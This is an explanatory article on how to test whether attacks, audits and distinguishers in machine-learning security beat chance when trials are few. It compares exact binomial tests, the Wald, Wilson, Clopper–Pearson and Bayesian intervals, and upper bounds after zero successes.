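# Reporting Whether Attacks, Audits and Distinguishers Beat Chance in Machine-Learning Security When Trials Are Few

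## What a count of successes can show

Machine-learning security is the study of how to attack systems built with machine learning and how well their defences hold. Much of its evidence consists of counts of successes. For example, a researcher tries a jailbreak (a prompt meant to make a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse) 20 times, and it works 15 times. Four teams audit a model with a deliberately planted flaw, and three find it. A program guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data, and it is right somewhat more often than wrong. In each case, the question is whether the successes reflect a real ability or whether luck would have produced about as many.

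Luck mostly averages out over thousands of attempts, but studies in this field often have only a handful, because a single attempt can require training a whole model or a week of an expert's time. Ordinary tests of language models have also been getting smaller. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that specialised benchmarks with high-quality labels are expensive to build, so they tend to have tens to hundreds of questions per task. One set of competition mathematics problems has 15.

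The statistics for such cases are old. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a reprint of a 1935 chapter, showed that eight cups were enough to test a woman's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first.

### Ten guesses at a hidden bit

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. They draw a sample from source A if the coin lands heads and from source B if it lands tails, then give the sample to a distinguisher, a procedure that guesses which source it came from. In ten trials, each with a new toss, the distinguisher is right 8 times.

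Cryptographers define security with a game of this kind. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (Calderon, Johansson and Günlü, 2026) uses a version in which an adversary picks two messages, a challenger encrypts one chosen at random, and the adversary guesses which. The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

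Each guess is a trial: one run of an experiment that ends in success or failure. The success probability, written p, is the long-run share of such trials that would succeed. Nobody knows p. What the experimenter knows is the observed share, 0.8, which is a different thing and would probably change if they ran the ten trials again. The chance rate is the success probability of someone with no real signal. It is 1/2 here because the coin is fair; in other experiments it is some other number, and finding it can be most of the work. The advantage over chance is p − 1/2. (Some cryptographers double it, so that it runs from 0 to 1.)

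If the trials are independent and all have the same success probability, the number of successes in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

P(exactly k successes) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed.

Suppose the distinguisher has no signal, so p = 1/2. Every sequence of ten right and wrong answers then has the same probability, 1 in 1,024. There are 45 sequences with 8 right, 10 with 9, and 1 with all 10. So a guesser gets 8 or more right with probability 56/1,024, which is 0.055. This calculation is the exact binomial test, and 0.055 is its one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. For 9 right out of 10, the p-value is 11/1,024, or 0.011.

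We count scores of 9 and 10 along with the distinguisher's 8 because a score's rarity alone means little. Exactly 500 right out of 1,000 has a probability of only 0.025 under pure guessing, but nobody would take it for a signal. Fisher made this point by imagining that chance produced perfect scores more often than near-perfect ones. A near-perfect score would then impress no one, however rare it was.

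Researchers conventionally call a p-value of 0.05 or less "significant", and 8 of 10 just misses with a p-value of 0.055. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, warns that a conclusion does not change from false to true at a threshold, and that a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, is only weak evidence against chance. So 8 of 10 is weak evidence of a signal, and a p-value of 0.045 would be weak evidence too. Ten trials cannot produce that value, because one more correct guess lowers the p-value to 0.011.

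### What the calculation takes for granted

The two assumptions, independence and a common success probability, do different amounts of work depending on what one wants to know.

The binomial distribution assumes independent trials with a constant probability of success. When testing against chance, the experimenter can easily satisfy these assumptions by design. If the hidden bits are independent fair coin tosses and nothing else reveals them, a guesser with no signal is right with probability 1/2 on each trial, independently of the others, even if it always answers "A" or alternates its answers. Fisher made this argument for randomisation using a tea-tasting experiment. The cups would always differ somewhat in temperature or strength, but if chance alone decides which cup gets which treatment, those differences do not invalidate the test.

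The p-value also depends on how the samples were randomised. Suppose the experimenter uses exactly five samples from each source, and the distinguisher uses this fact to label five of each. There are 252 ways to split ten samples into two fives, and 26 of them give 8 or more right. The p-value for the same "8 out of 10" is then 26/252, or 0.103, almost twice the binomial figure. Fisher's own design had this form, with four cups of each kind. The probability of a perfect score by chance was 1 in 70, and the probability of one mistake of each kind or better was 17 in 70, so only a perfect score would have been convincing. If a coin toss had decided each cup instead, the probability of getting all 8 right would have been 1 in 256, and the probability of getting 7 or more right would have been 9 in 256, about 0.035, so a single mistake would have been acceptable.

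A leak distorts the result more than a miscounted design does. Fisher noted that if every milk-first cup had also contained sugar, someone who could taste only the sugar would sort the cups perfectly half the time, by guessing which group was which. A file length or timestamp that differs between the two sources would let a distinguisher do the same. This is one reason Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once. A small p-value may mean that the distinguisher works, that the bits leaked, or that somebody tried twenty distinguishers and reported the best.

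Estimating the size of p also requires trials that resemble the ones the claim is about and are independent of one another. Ten ciphertexts made with one weak key may provide much evidence about that key but little about others. Ten questions about the same passage of text, an example Bowyer and colleagues discuss, tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten questions about ten passages.

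### The fewest successes that count

Before running an experiment, it is worth working out which results could reach the threshold. Fisher wrote that an experiment is useless if no result it could produce would satisfy the person running it. Four trials at a chance rate of 1/2 are useless in this sense if the threshold is 0.05, because even a perfect score has a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625.

| Trials | Fewest successes for one-sided p ≤ 0.05 | One-sided p-value at that count | Fewest successes for two-sided p ≤ 0.05 | Chance of reaching the one-sided count if p is really 0.8 |
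|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | impossible | – | impossible | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | impossible | 33% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.035 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 9 | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 15 | 80% |
| 50 | 32 | 0.032 | 33 | over 99% |
| 100 | 59 | 0.044 | 61 | over 99% |

The last column gives the test's power, the probability that it will detect a signal of a stated size. A distinguisher that is right four times in five is strong by most standards, yet with ten trials it will fail to reach significance more often than not. It does better with eight trials than with ten because successes come in whole numbers. With ten trials, the lowest count that reaches significance has a p-value of 0.011, so the test is much stricter than its nominal 0.05.

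### One-sided and two-sided tests

The p-values so far count only results better than chance. A two-sided test also counts results equally far below it. At a chance rate of 1/2 the distribution is symmetric, so the two-sided p-value is double, which gives 0.109 for 8 of 10 and 0.021 for 9 of 10.

Whether a test should be one-sided or two-sided depends on the claim being tested. Greenland and colleagues reject the common advice always to use two-sided p-values. If the claim is that something is better than a given standard, the test should be one-sided, provided the researcher says so and explains why. AWRI's *Paired Comparison*, a guide from the Australian Wine Research Institute, has tasters say which of two wines is higher in some attribute, such as sweetness, when the answer is already known from chemistry. Only correct answers count as evidence of skill, so the test is one-sided and 7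 out of 8 is enough. AWRI's *Paired Preference* has tasters say which wine they like better. Either wine could be preferred, so the test is two-sided and 8 out of 8 are needed.

Most attacks, like the sweetness test, call for a one-sided test, because an attack that does worse than chance has failed and nobody would have published it as a success. Distinguishers are less clear-cut, because reversing the answers of one that is reliably wrong makes it reliably right. Calderon and colleagues therefore count a deviation from 1/2 in either direction as a break and use a two-sided test. A researcher who would have reversed the answers after seeing 2 right out of 10 should also use a two-sided test.

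A researcher has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the data. Someone who always tests in whichever direction the result points has a real false-positive rate of up to twice the one they report. Users can also leave the choice of test to a software default without noticing. SciPy's *binomtest*, a widely used Python routine, defaults to a two-sided test against a chance rate of 1/2, so a user who enters 8 successes in 10 trials gets a p-value of 0.109 unless they change the settings.

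### Above chance, and by how much

A p-value is evidence about whether the success probability is above chance, not about how large it is. An attack that barely beats chance can still produce a very small p-value if it is run enough times.

Calderon and colleagues trained neural networks to tell apart ciphertexts from RC4, an old cipher with a known bias. The networks were right on 50.12 to 50.16 per cent of trials, an advantage of less than two thousandths. With some 30 million guesses per network, the p-values were 4.3 × 10⁻³⁸ or smaller, so there is no serious doubt that a signal exists. The distinguisher that got 8 out of 10 right has an observed advantage of 0.3, about two hundred times as large, but luck could still explain it. Whether the existence or the size of an advantage matters more depends on the use. Any dependable advantage is a flaw in a cipher that ought to leak nothing,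 while someone deciding whether to deploy a chatbot mostly needs to know how often a jailbreak works.

Researchers usually report an interval to show how large the success probability might be. One way to build it is to run the same exact test against every possible success probability and keep the values that the data do not reject. For 8 successes in 10 trials, this gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.97. "95%" means that intervals built this way contain the true value in at least, or about, 95% of repeated experiments. The actual percentage is called the method's coverage. With few trials, coverage can differ considerably from the stated 95%, and the size of the difference depends on the method.

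The 95% is a property of the procedure that produces the interval, not the probability that p lies between 0.44 and 0.97. Stating such a probability requires a prior, a probability distribution assigned to p before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior, and a range that holds 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. If the prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, 8 successes in 10 trials give a credible interval of about 0.48 to 0.94, with 97% of the posterior above 1/2. A different prior would give different numbers, and with ten trials the difference can be large.

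### The usual misreadings

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the attack is only guessing, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true. The most common mistake is to read it that way, for example by taking a p-value of 0.055 to mean that there is a 5.5% chance that a distinguisher is only guessing.

The p-value can be far from the probability that a distinguisher is only guessing. Suppose that one in ten of the distinguishers people try works, with a success probability of 0.8, and that the rest guess. A working distinguisher gets exactly 8 of 10 trials right with probability 0.302, and a guesser does so with probability 0.044. Out of 1,000 distinguishers, about 30 working ones and 40 guessers will score 8, so a distinguisher with that score has a 57% chance of being a guesser. If half of all distinguishers worked, that chance would be 13%, but the p-value would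 still be 0.055.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. By the 0.05 convention, 8 of 10 is non-significant, yet a success probability of 0.8 makes this score about seven times as probable as pure guessing does. Greenland and colleagues observe that any p-value below 1 means that some other hypothesis fits the data better than the one under test. They also describe five studies that are each non-significant, with a p-value of 0.10, but have a combined p-value of 0.01.

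Even people trained in statistics often make these mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. Large majorities also misread confidence intervals, but intervals do seem to reduce the mistake that matters most when trials are few, which is taking a non-significant result to mean "no effect". Among Australian students, 39% made this mistake when they saw the result as a test, and 13% did when they saw it as a confidence interval.

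## Twenty trials: comparing the interval methods

An exact test gave the interval of 0.44 to 0.97 for 8 right guesses in 10. The formula in most introductory textbooks gives 0.55 to 1.05 for the same data. That range excludes 1/2, so a reader would conclude that the distinguisher works, although the exact p-value is 0.055. It also extends above 1, the maximum possible probability. With thousands of trials the methods nearly agree, but with ten or twenty the choice of method can determine the conclusion.

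Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation because they think people who evaluate language models use the textbook formula on too little data. Their real-data example is a 20-question LangChain benchmark in which a model must spell out a given string using 26 tools that each type one letter. For some models from 2023, the textbook interval extended outside the range from 0 to 1 or shrank to a single point. Those models are long out of date, but the same two faults appeared when they computed intervals for a set of 15 competition mathematics problems from 2025.

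If 15 of 20 independent trials succeed and the chance rate is 1/2, the one-sided p-value is 0.021, which is fairly good evidence of a signal. The next step is to estimate how large the success probability might be.

### Seven intervals for the same count

Here x is the number of successes, n is the number of trials, and p̂ is the observed share x/n, which is 0.75. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.025.

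The textbook formula is the Wald interval. By the central limit theorem, the observed share in a large number of independent trials follows a nearly normal, bell-shaped distribution around p. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Nobody knows p, so the method puts p̂ in its place:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 15 of 20 the estimated standard deviation, called the standard error, is 0.097, and the interval is 0.560 to 0.940.

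Substituting p̂ for p causes most of the trouble. If all 20 trials succeed, p̂(1 − p̂) is 1 × 0, so the standard error is zero and the interval is the single point 1. Taken literally, this means the system certainly never fails, yet a system with a success probability of 0.9 gets 20 out of 20 in 12% of repeated experiments. With 0 successes, the standard error is also zero and the interval is the single point 0. With 17, 18 or 19 successes, the interval has some width but extends above 1.

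Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the same normal approximation but keeps p in the standard error. A candidate value of p belongs in the interval if the observed share lies within z standard errors of it, using the standard error that this value of p would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

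(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

For 15 successes in 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.531 to 0.888. It extends further below the observed 0.75 than above it because the standard error is 0.112 at the lower end and 0.070 at the upper end. Its width cannot be zero, because the term z²/4 stays positive even when p̂(1 − p̂) is zero.

The statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull wanted a version that beginners could remember. They kept Wilson's midpoint and put it into the Wald formula. With ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (x + z²/2)/ñ, the interval is

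p̃ ± z · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ)

Since z² is close to 4, this amounts to adding two successes and two failures and then using the textbook formula, here with 17 successes in 24 trials.

Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, does without the normal approximation. Its lower end is the value of p at which 15 or more successes would have a probability of exactly 0.025, and its upper end is the value at which 15 or fewer would:

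P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 at the lower end, and P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 at the upper end

This is the exact interval from the ten-guess example. For any true p, the interval lies entirely above p only if the count falls in an upper tail with probability at most 0.025. The same limit applies to the lower tail, where the interval lies entirely below p, so the interval misses p at most 5% of the time. Because counts are whole numbers, each tail's probability is usually less than 0.025, and the interval then contains p more than 95% of the time.

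*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the ends of the interval as points of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, so they can be computed without solving these equations by trial and error. The lower end is the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

The same family gives the usual credible intervals. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the posterior after x successes in n trials is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), so the prior acts like a extra successes and b extra failures. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and 15 of 20 turns it into Beta(16, 6). The Jeffreys prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which puts more weight near 0 and 1, and the posterior is Beta(15.5, 5.5). In either case the 95% interval runs from the 2.5% point of the posterior to the 97.5% point. (How to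 choose a prior is a question for the case of the four audit teams.)

Thulin noticed a link between the Clopper–Pearson interval and the uniform prior. The Clopper–Pearson lower end for 15 of 20 equals the uniform-prior lower end for 14 of 19, and its upper end equals the uniform-prior upper end for 15 of 19. In effect, the Clopper–Pearson lower end leaves out one success and the upper end leaves out one failure, which makes the interval wider than the uniform-prior one.

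The bootstrap resamples the observed results. A computer draws 20 results with replacement from the 15 successes and 5 failures, records the share of successes, and repeats this many times (10,000 in the study by Bowyer and colleagues). The interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the recorded shares. With yes-or-no data, the interval can be calculated without resampling, because the number of successes in a resample follows the binomial distribution with n = 20 and p = 0.75. The exact interval is 0.55 to 0.90. With 10,000 resamples, random noise would move the upper end to 0.95 in about three runs out of ten.

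| Method | 95% interval for 15 of 20 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.560 to 0.940 | 0.380 |
| Wilson | 0.531 to 0.888 | 0.357 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.528 to 0.892 | 0.364 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.509 to 0.913 | 0.404 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.536 to 0.898 | 0.362 |
| Uniform prior | 0.528 to 0.887 | 0.359 |
| Bootstrap | 0.55 to 0.90 | 0.35 |

All seven intervals exclude 1/2, so each method indicates a signal at this count. The methods differ in the smallest advantage over chance that fits the data, which is 0.06 for the Wald interval and 0.01 for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

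The Wald interval is centred in the wrong place, even though it is wider than Wilson's. Its midpoint is the observed share, 0.75, whereas Wilson's formula moves the midpoint towards 1/2, to 0.71. The Wald interval's extra width is typical. In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that the Agresti–Coull interval is always the longest of the alternatives they studied, and that the others are shorter on average than the Wald interval except when p is near 0 or 1.

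### What the simulation found

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true success probability, which is never known for real benchmarks, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data. They drew 100 success probabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each one they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), which makes 80,000 datasets. They built intervals by every method except Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys, at 100 nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. They repeated this with five random seeds, and the standard errors in coverage were about 0.001 or less.

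The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage and were wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Even at 100 trials, a nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level at every sample size, and the Clopper–Pearson interval exceeded it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or the Bayesian one. They argue that both are about as easy to compute as the Wald interval and do no worse on large samples, so there is no reason to look for the sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe.

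When p is uniform between 0 and 1, the Wald interval loses much of its coverage on datasets with only successes or only failures, where it collapses to a single point and misses p. Every count from 0 to n is equally probable, so these datasets make up 2 out of every n + 1. With three trials that is half of all datasets, so the Wald interval cannot cover p more than 50% of the time, whatever its nominal level. With 100 trials it is 2 in 101, so collapsed intervals account for about 2 percentage points of the Wald interval's 7.5% miss rate. The remaining 5.5 points are close to the nominal 5.

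So the 92.5% figure depends heavily on success probabilities close to 0 or 1. With 100 trials and a true p of 1/2, the Wald interval covers 94.3% of the time, close to the nominal 95%. With a true p of 0.02, it covers about 87%. Attacks that rarely work are common in security, so the interval is often used where its coverage is poor.

The bootstrap fails for related reasons. Its resamples come from the observed results, so they spread around p̂ with the same standard error as the Wald interval. If all 20 trials succeed, so does every resample, and the interval collapses to the single point 1. With only three trials, 3 successes give the same result, and 2 successes give an interval from 0 to 1. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) also notes that the bootstrap standard error of an average is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) compared with the usual formula, a shortfall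 of 2.5% for 20 observations and 18% for 3. Taking more resamples fixes none of these problems, because the resamples all come from the same small sample. For the very smallest samples, the paper suggests making additional assumptions instead, such as a parametric family. For independent yes-or-no trials, the binomial distribution is such a family and requires no further assumption.

### How far to trust an average

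The uniform-prior interval's good result was mathematically guaranteed, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true values from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior. Among simulated cases with 15 successes in 20 trials, for example, the true values follow the posterior, Beta(16, 6). The interval contains 95% of that posterior by construction, so it contains the true value in 95% of those cases. The same holds for every other count, so average coverage is 95% at every sample size, apart from simulation noise. Wilson's interval does not assume that prior, so its good coverage is more informative.

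Averaging also hides how coverage varies with the success probability p. Average coverage of 95% could mean 95% at every p, or 99% at some values and 85% at others. The average suits someone who evaluates hundreds of systems and wants about 95% of the intervals to be right. A researcher testing one attack on one system has a single unknown p, and coverage at that value might be well below the average.

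Bowyer and colleagues checked both points in an appendix. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true values from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), which cluster around 0.5, 0.83 and 0.17 respectively. The mismatch affected coverage by making the Bayesian intervals too wide, a cautious error that shrank quickly as the number of trials grew. They also fixed the success probability at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 and simulated 3,000 datasets for each, with much the same results. In these checks, the coverage of the Bayesian intervals generally did not fall below that of the Wald interval, and it was often better when trials were few.

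This answers the objection for success probabilities in the middle of the range. The three alternative distributions put nearly all their weight between about 0.1 and 0.9, though, and the most extreme fixed value was 0.95. Closer to the edge, the uniform-prior interval can fail completely. After 0 successes in 20 trials, the 2.5% point of the posterior is 0.0012. Every other count gives a higher lower end. If the true success probability is below 0.0012, then no possible result produces an interval that contains it, and coverage is zero. The code that Bowyer and colleagues print computes this kind of interval. There is a simple repair, which is to set the lower end to 0 when there are no successes and the upper end to 1 when there are no failures. (What to report when every attack fails is the next case.)

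### Coverage at particular values

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed exact coverage for each success probability p and found the Wald interval far more erratic than textbooks suggest. With 100 trials, its coverage is 95.2% if p is 0.106 but 91.1% if p is 0.107. More trials can also lower coverage. When p is 1/2, a nominal 95% interval covers 95.1% of the time with 17 trials, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. With 20 trials, a nominal 99% interval has average coverage of 88.3% and does not reach 99% for any p.

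The most dramatic case is a success probability of 0.005, where the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop happens because counts are whole numbers. The interval for a single success just includes 0.005 with 591 trials and just misses it with 592. A single success has a probability of about 0.153 here, so coverage falls by that much.

Every method has such jumps to some degree. An exact calculation for 20 trials gives these figures for nominal 95% intervals:

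| Method | Coverage if p = 0.75 | Coverage if p = 0.80 | Coverage if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 89.5% | 92.1% | 63.9% |
| Wilson | 93.5% | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Agresti–Coull | 95.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 96.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Jeffreys prior | 93.5% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Uniform prior | 93.5% | 95.6% | 92.5% |

(The bootstrap is missing because its ends fall on multiples of 0.05, so its coverage at these values depends on whether an end point counts as inside.)

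At p = 0.95, the Wald interval's coverage is 63.9%, mostly because the interval again collapses to a single point when all 20 trials succeed, which happens 36% of the time. The other methods' coverage stays within a few percentage points of 95%. Wilson's coverage differs between p = 0.75 and p = 0.80 because its intervals contain the true value for counts of 12 to 18 at 0.75 and 13 to 19 at 0.80.

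Wilson's interval also has a weakness when the success probability p is close to 0 or 1. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage falls to about 84% when p is near 0.18/n, or about 0.009 with 20 trials. They proposed small corrections for the most extreme counts. They recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials, and Agresti–Coull for more because it is the simplest.

They also examined textbook warnings about the Wald interval. A common one is to use the interval only if np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. With 40 trials and p = 1/2, both are 20, yet coverage is still only 91.9%. Researchers also can't check whether the rule is met, because it depends on the unknown p.

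### Is guaranteed coverage worth the width?

Almost nobody now defends the Wald interval for small samples, but statisticians still disagree about the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues called it "wastefully conservative" and advised against it unless coverage must never fall below the nominal level. Several statisticians objected in comments published with their article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the premise that covering too often is as bad as covering too rarely. They compared the choice to hiring a fortune teller, where one would prefer a record better than advertised to one that is worse.

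Brown and colleagues replied that in modern practice "95%" means approximately 95%. They argued that insisting on a strict minimum in this one problem has little benefit, because most statistical models only approximate reality and many standard methods reach their nominal level only approximately. They conceded that the binomial model is unusual, because one can sometimes be confident that it holds very precisely.

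That concession matters in security experiments. In a guessing game with fair coin tosses and no leaks, the binomial model is exact for a guesser with no signal, so the argument that models are only approximate is weak. The argument is much stronger for benchmark questions, which differ in difficulty and may succeed or fail in groups. Jailbreak success rates can also involve such clustered trials. In these cases, a guarantee that assumes independence may not justify a wider interval.

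Thulin calculated that the Clopper–Pearson interval is, on average, longer than the Wilson, Jeffreys or Agresti–Coull interval by about 1/n, where n is the number of trials, almost regardless of p and the confidence level. With 20 trials that is 0.05, and for a result of 15 out of 20 the actual differences are 0.04 to 0.05. Reaching an average width of d takes roughly 2/d more trials with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys. For a width of 0.2 when p is near 1/2, Thulin's formula gives 106 trials for Clopper–Pearson, compared with about 96 for Jeffreys. Running ten extra prompts is easy, but if each trial means training a model, ten extra trials may be infeasible.

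Without the guarantee, coverage can fall below 95% for some values of p. With 250 trials and p anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, the minimum coverage is about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. One could widen the Jeffreys interval until its coverage never fell below 95%, but Thulin found that this eliminates the savings in trials. In an example with an average width of 0.04, the widened interval needed about 186 more trials than Clopper–Pearson, so anyone who needs the guarantee may as well use Clopper–Pearson.

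Other exact intervals are shorter than Clopper–Pearson and keep its coverage guarantee. Corcoran and Mehta favoured the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, which with 25 trials was on average at most 0.025 longer than the Jeffreys interval. They called the difference negligible, but Brown and colleagues put it at up to 8% and disagreed. Thulin objects that the 90% Blyth–Still–Casella interval need not lie inside the 95% one, so lowering the confidence level can add values that the higher level excluded.

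Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, adjusted the nominal level of the Clopper–Pearson interval to target average coverage. The adjusted interval is shorter, but its coverage is no longer guaranteed to reach the intended level at every p. The choice between guaranteed and average coverage also arises in astronomy. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) argues for Bayesian intervals because the coverage of Clopper–Pearson intervals is, on average, far above the nominal level in small and medium samples.

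Which interval method is better depends mostly on the purpose. A researcher who announces that a cipher leaks or that a vendor's stated guarantee is false is making a claim about one particular system. A wrong announcement is harmful, and good average coverage over other possible systems doesn't excuse it, so a method with guaranteed coverage is appropriate. If the purpose is to estimate how often a jailbreak works, errors in either direction are about equally bad, and a shorter interval with roughly the right coverage is more useful. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are good choices for this, though they need care when the success rate is near 0 or 1.

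### A lower bound and a one-sided test

A claim that something beats chance needs only a lower limit. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, L, puts the whole 5% in one tail. It is the value of p at which x or more successes would have a probability of exactly 0.05:

P(X ≥ x) = 0.05 at p = L

The probability of getting at least x successes rises with p, so at a chance rate p₀ it is below 0.05 if p₀ is below L and above 0.05 if p₀ is above L. This probability at p₀ is the one-sided p-value of the exact binomial test. The lower bound L therefore exceeds the chance rate exactly when the test rejects chance at the 0.05 level.

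For 15 of 20, L is 0.544, which exceeds 1/2 and agrees with the p-value of 0.021. For 14 of 20, L is 0.492 and the p-value is 0.058, so neither rules out chance. The bound is more useful than the p-value because readers can compare it with any chance rate. If someone with no signal could actually succeed 60% of the time, a reader could see that 0.544 is too low to rule out chance, and the exact test at that rate agrees, with a p-value of 0.126.

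The test and the interval match only if they use the same error rate. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 0.025 in its lower tail, so its lower end corresponds to a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. With 7 successes in 8 trials, the one-sided p-value is 0.035. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.529, which excludes 1/2, but the two-sided 95% interval starts at 0.473 and so includes it. A report that gives both the one-sided test and the two-sided interval will look inconsistent unless it explains this difference.

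A one-sided claim also requires an exact bound. Wilson's interval does well as a two-sided interval partly because its errors at the two ends offset each other, which doesn't help a one-sided claim. For 15 successes in 20 trials, Wilson's lower end is 0.531. If p were 0.531, the probability of 15 or more successes would be 0.039, well above the intended 0.025. Thulin left the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of the comparison because they perform so poorly. For 14 of 20, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.516, which is above chance, although the exact p-value is 0.058.

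## When every attack fails

If 100 attacks on a system all fail, the Wald interval for the success probability is the single point 0. Yet if each attack had a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding, all 100 would still fail 61% of the time. The failures rule out only the higher success probabilities, so the number to report is an upper bound, the highest success probability that still fits the data.

In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025) asked how many failed attacks it takes to establish such a bound. Their target was a simulated processor, not a learned model. This case is simpler than most in machine-learning security because the same attack can be rerun with fresh random noise.

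### Side-channel attacks on a processor

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. Li and colleagues simulated a side-channel attack called prime and probe, in which the attacker fills the processor's cache (a small, fast memory that programs share) with their own data. After the victim encrypts something, the attacker reads the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used, which depends on the secret key. Other programs' use of the cache hides some of the signal.

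The attacker had 2,500 rounds before the victim changed the key, and the attack succeeded only if it recovered all 16 bytes, so each whole attack counts as one trial. With 35 attacks at each of five noise levels, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success probability was 77% to 98% at the lowest noise level and 2% to 23% at the highest. With 100 attacks, the intervals were narrower, at 83% to 96% and 3% to 15%.

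Li and colleagues then considered samples in which every attack fails. They report that 4 failed attacks give 95% confidence that the success probability is below 0.5, and that 28, 58 and 298 give the same confidence for 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. A short calculation shows that each of these numbers is one too low.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 0.05:

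(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher p would produce n failures in a row less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to a chosen level F takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) trials, rounded up, which gives 5, 29, 59 and 299 for the four levels. At p = 0.5, four failures in a row have a probability of 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so the confidence is 93.75%. The other three figures from Li and colleagues miss 95% by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly matters in practice. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula and also gives 299 for a level of 0.01.

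The bound can be approximated with mental arithmetic. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996, so the equation becomes np ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", long familiar in medicine for new treatments that have caused no serious complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the seminal discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in a 1983 paper that zero observed events do not mean zero risk. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form −ln(α)/n for confidence level 1 − α. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and showing that an attack works less than 1% of the time takes 459 failures.

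| Failed attempts, no successes | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

These bounds are one-sided. Software that reports a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval will give 0.036 for 100 failures instead of 0.030.

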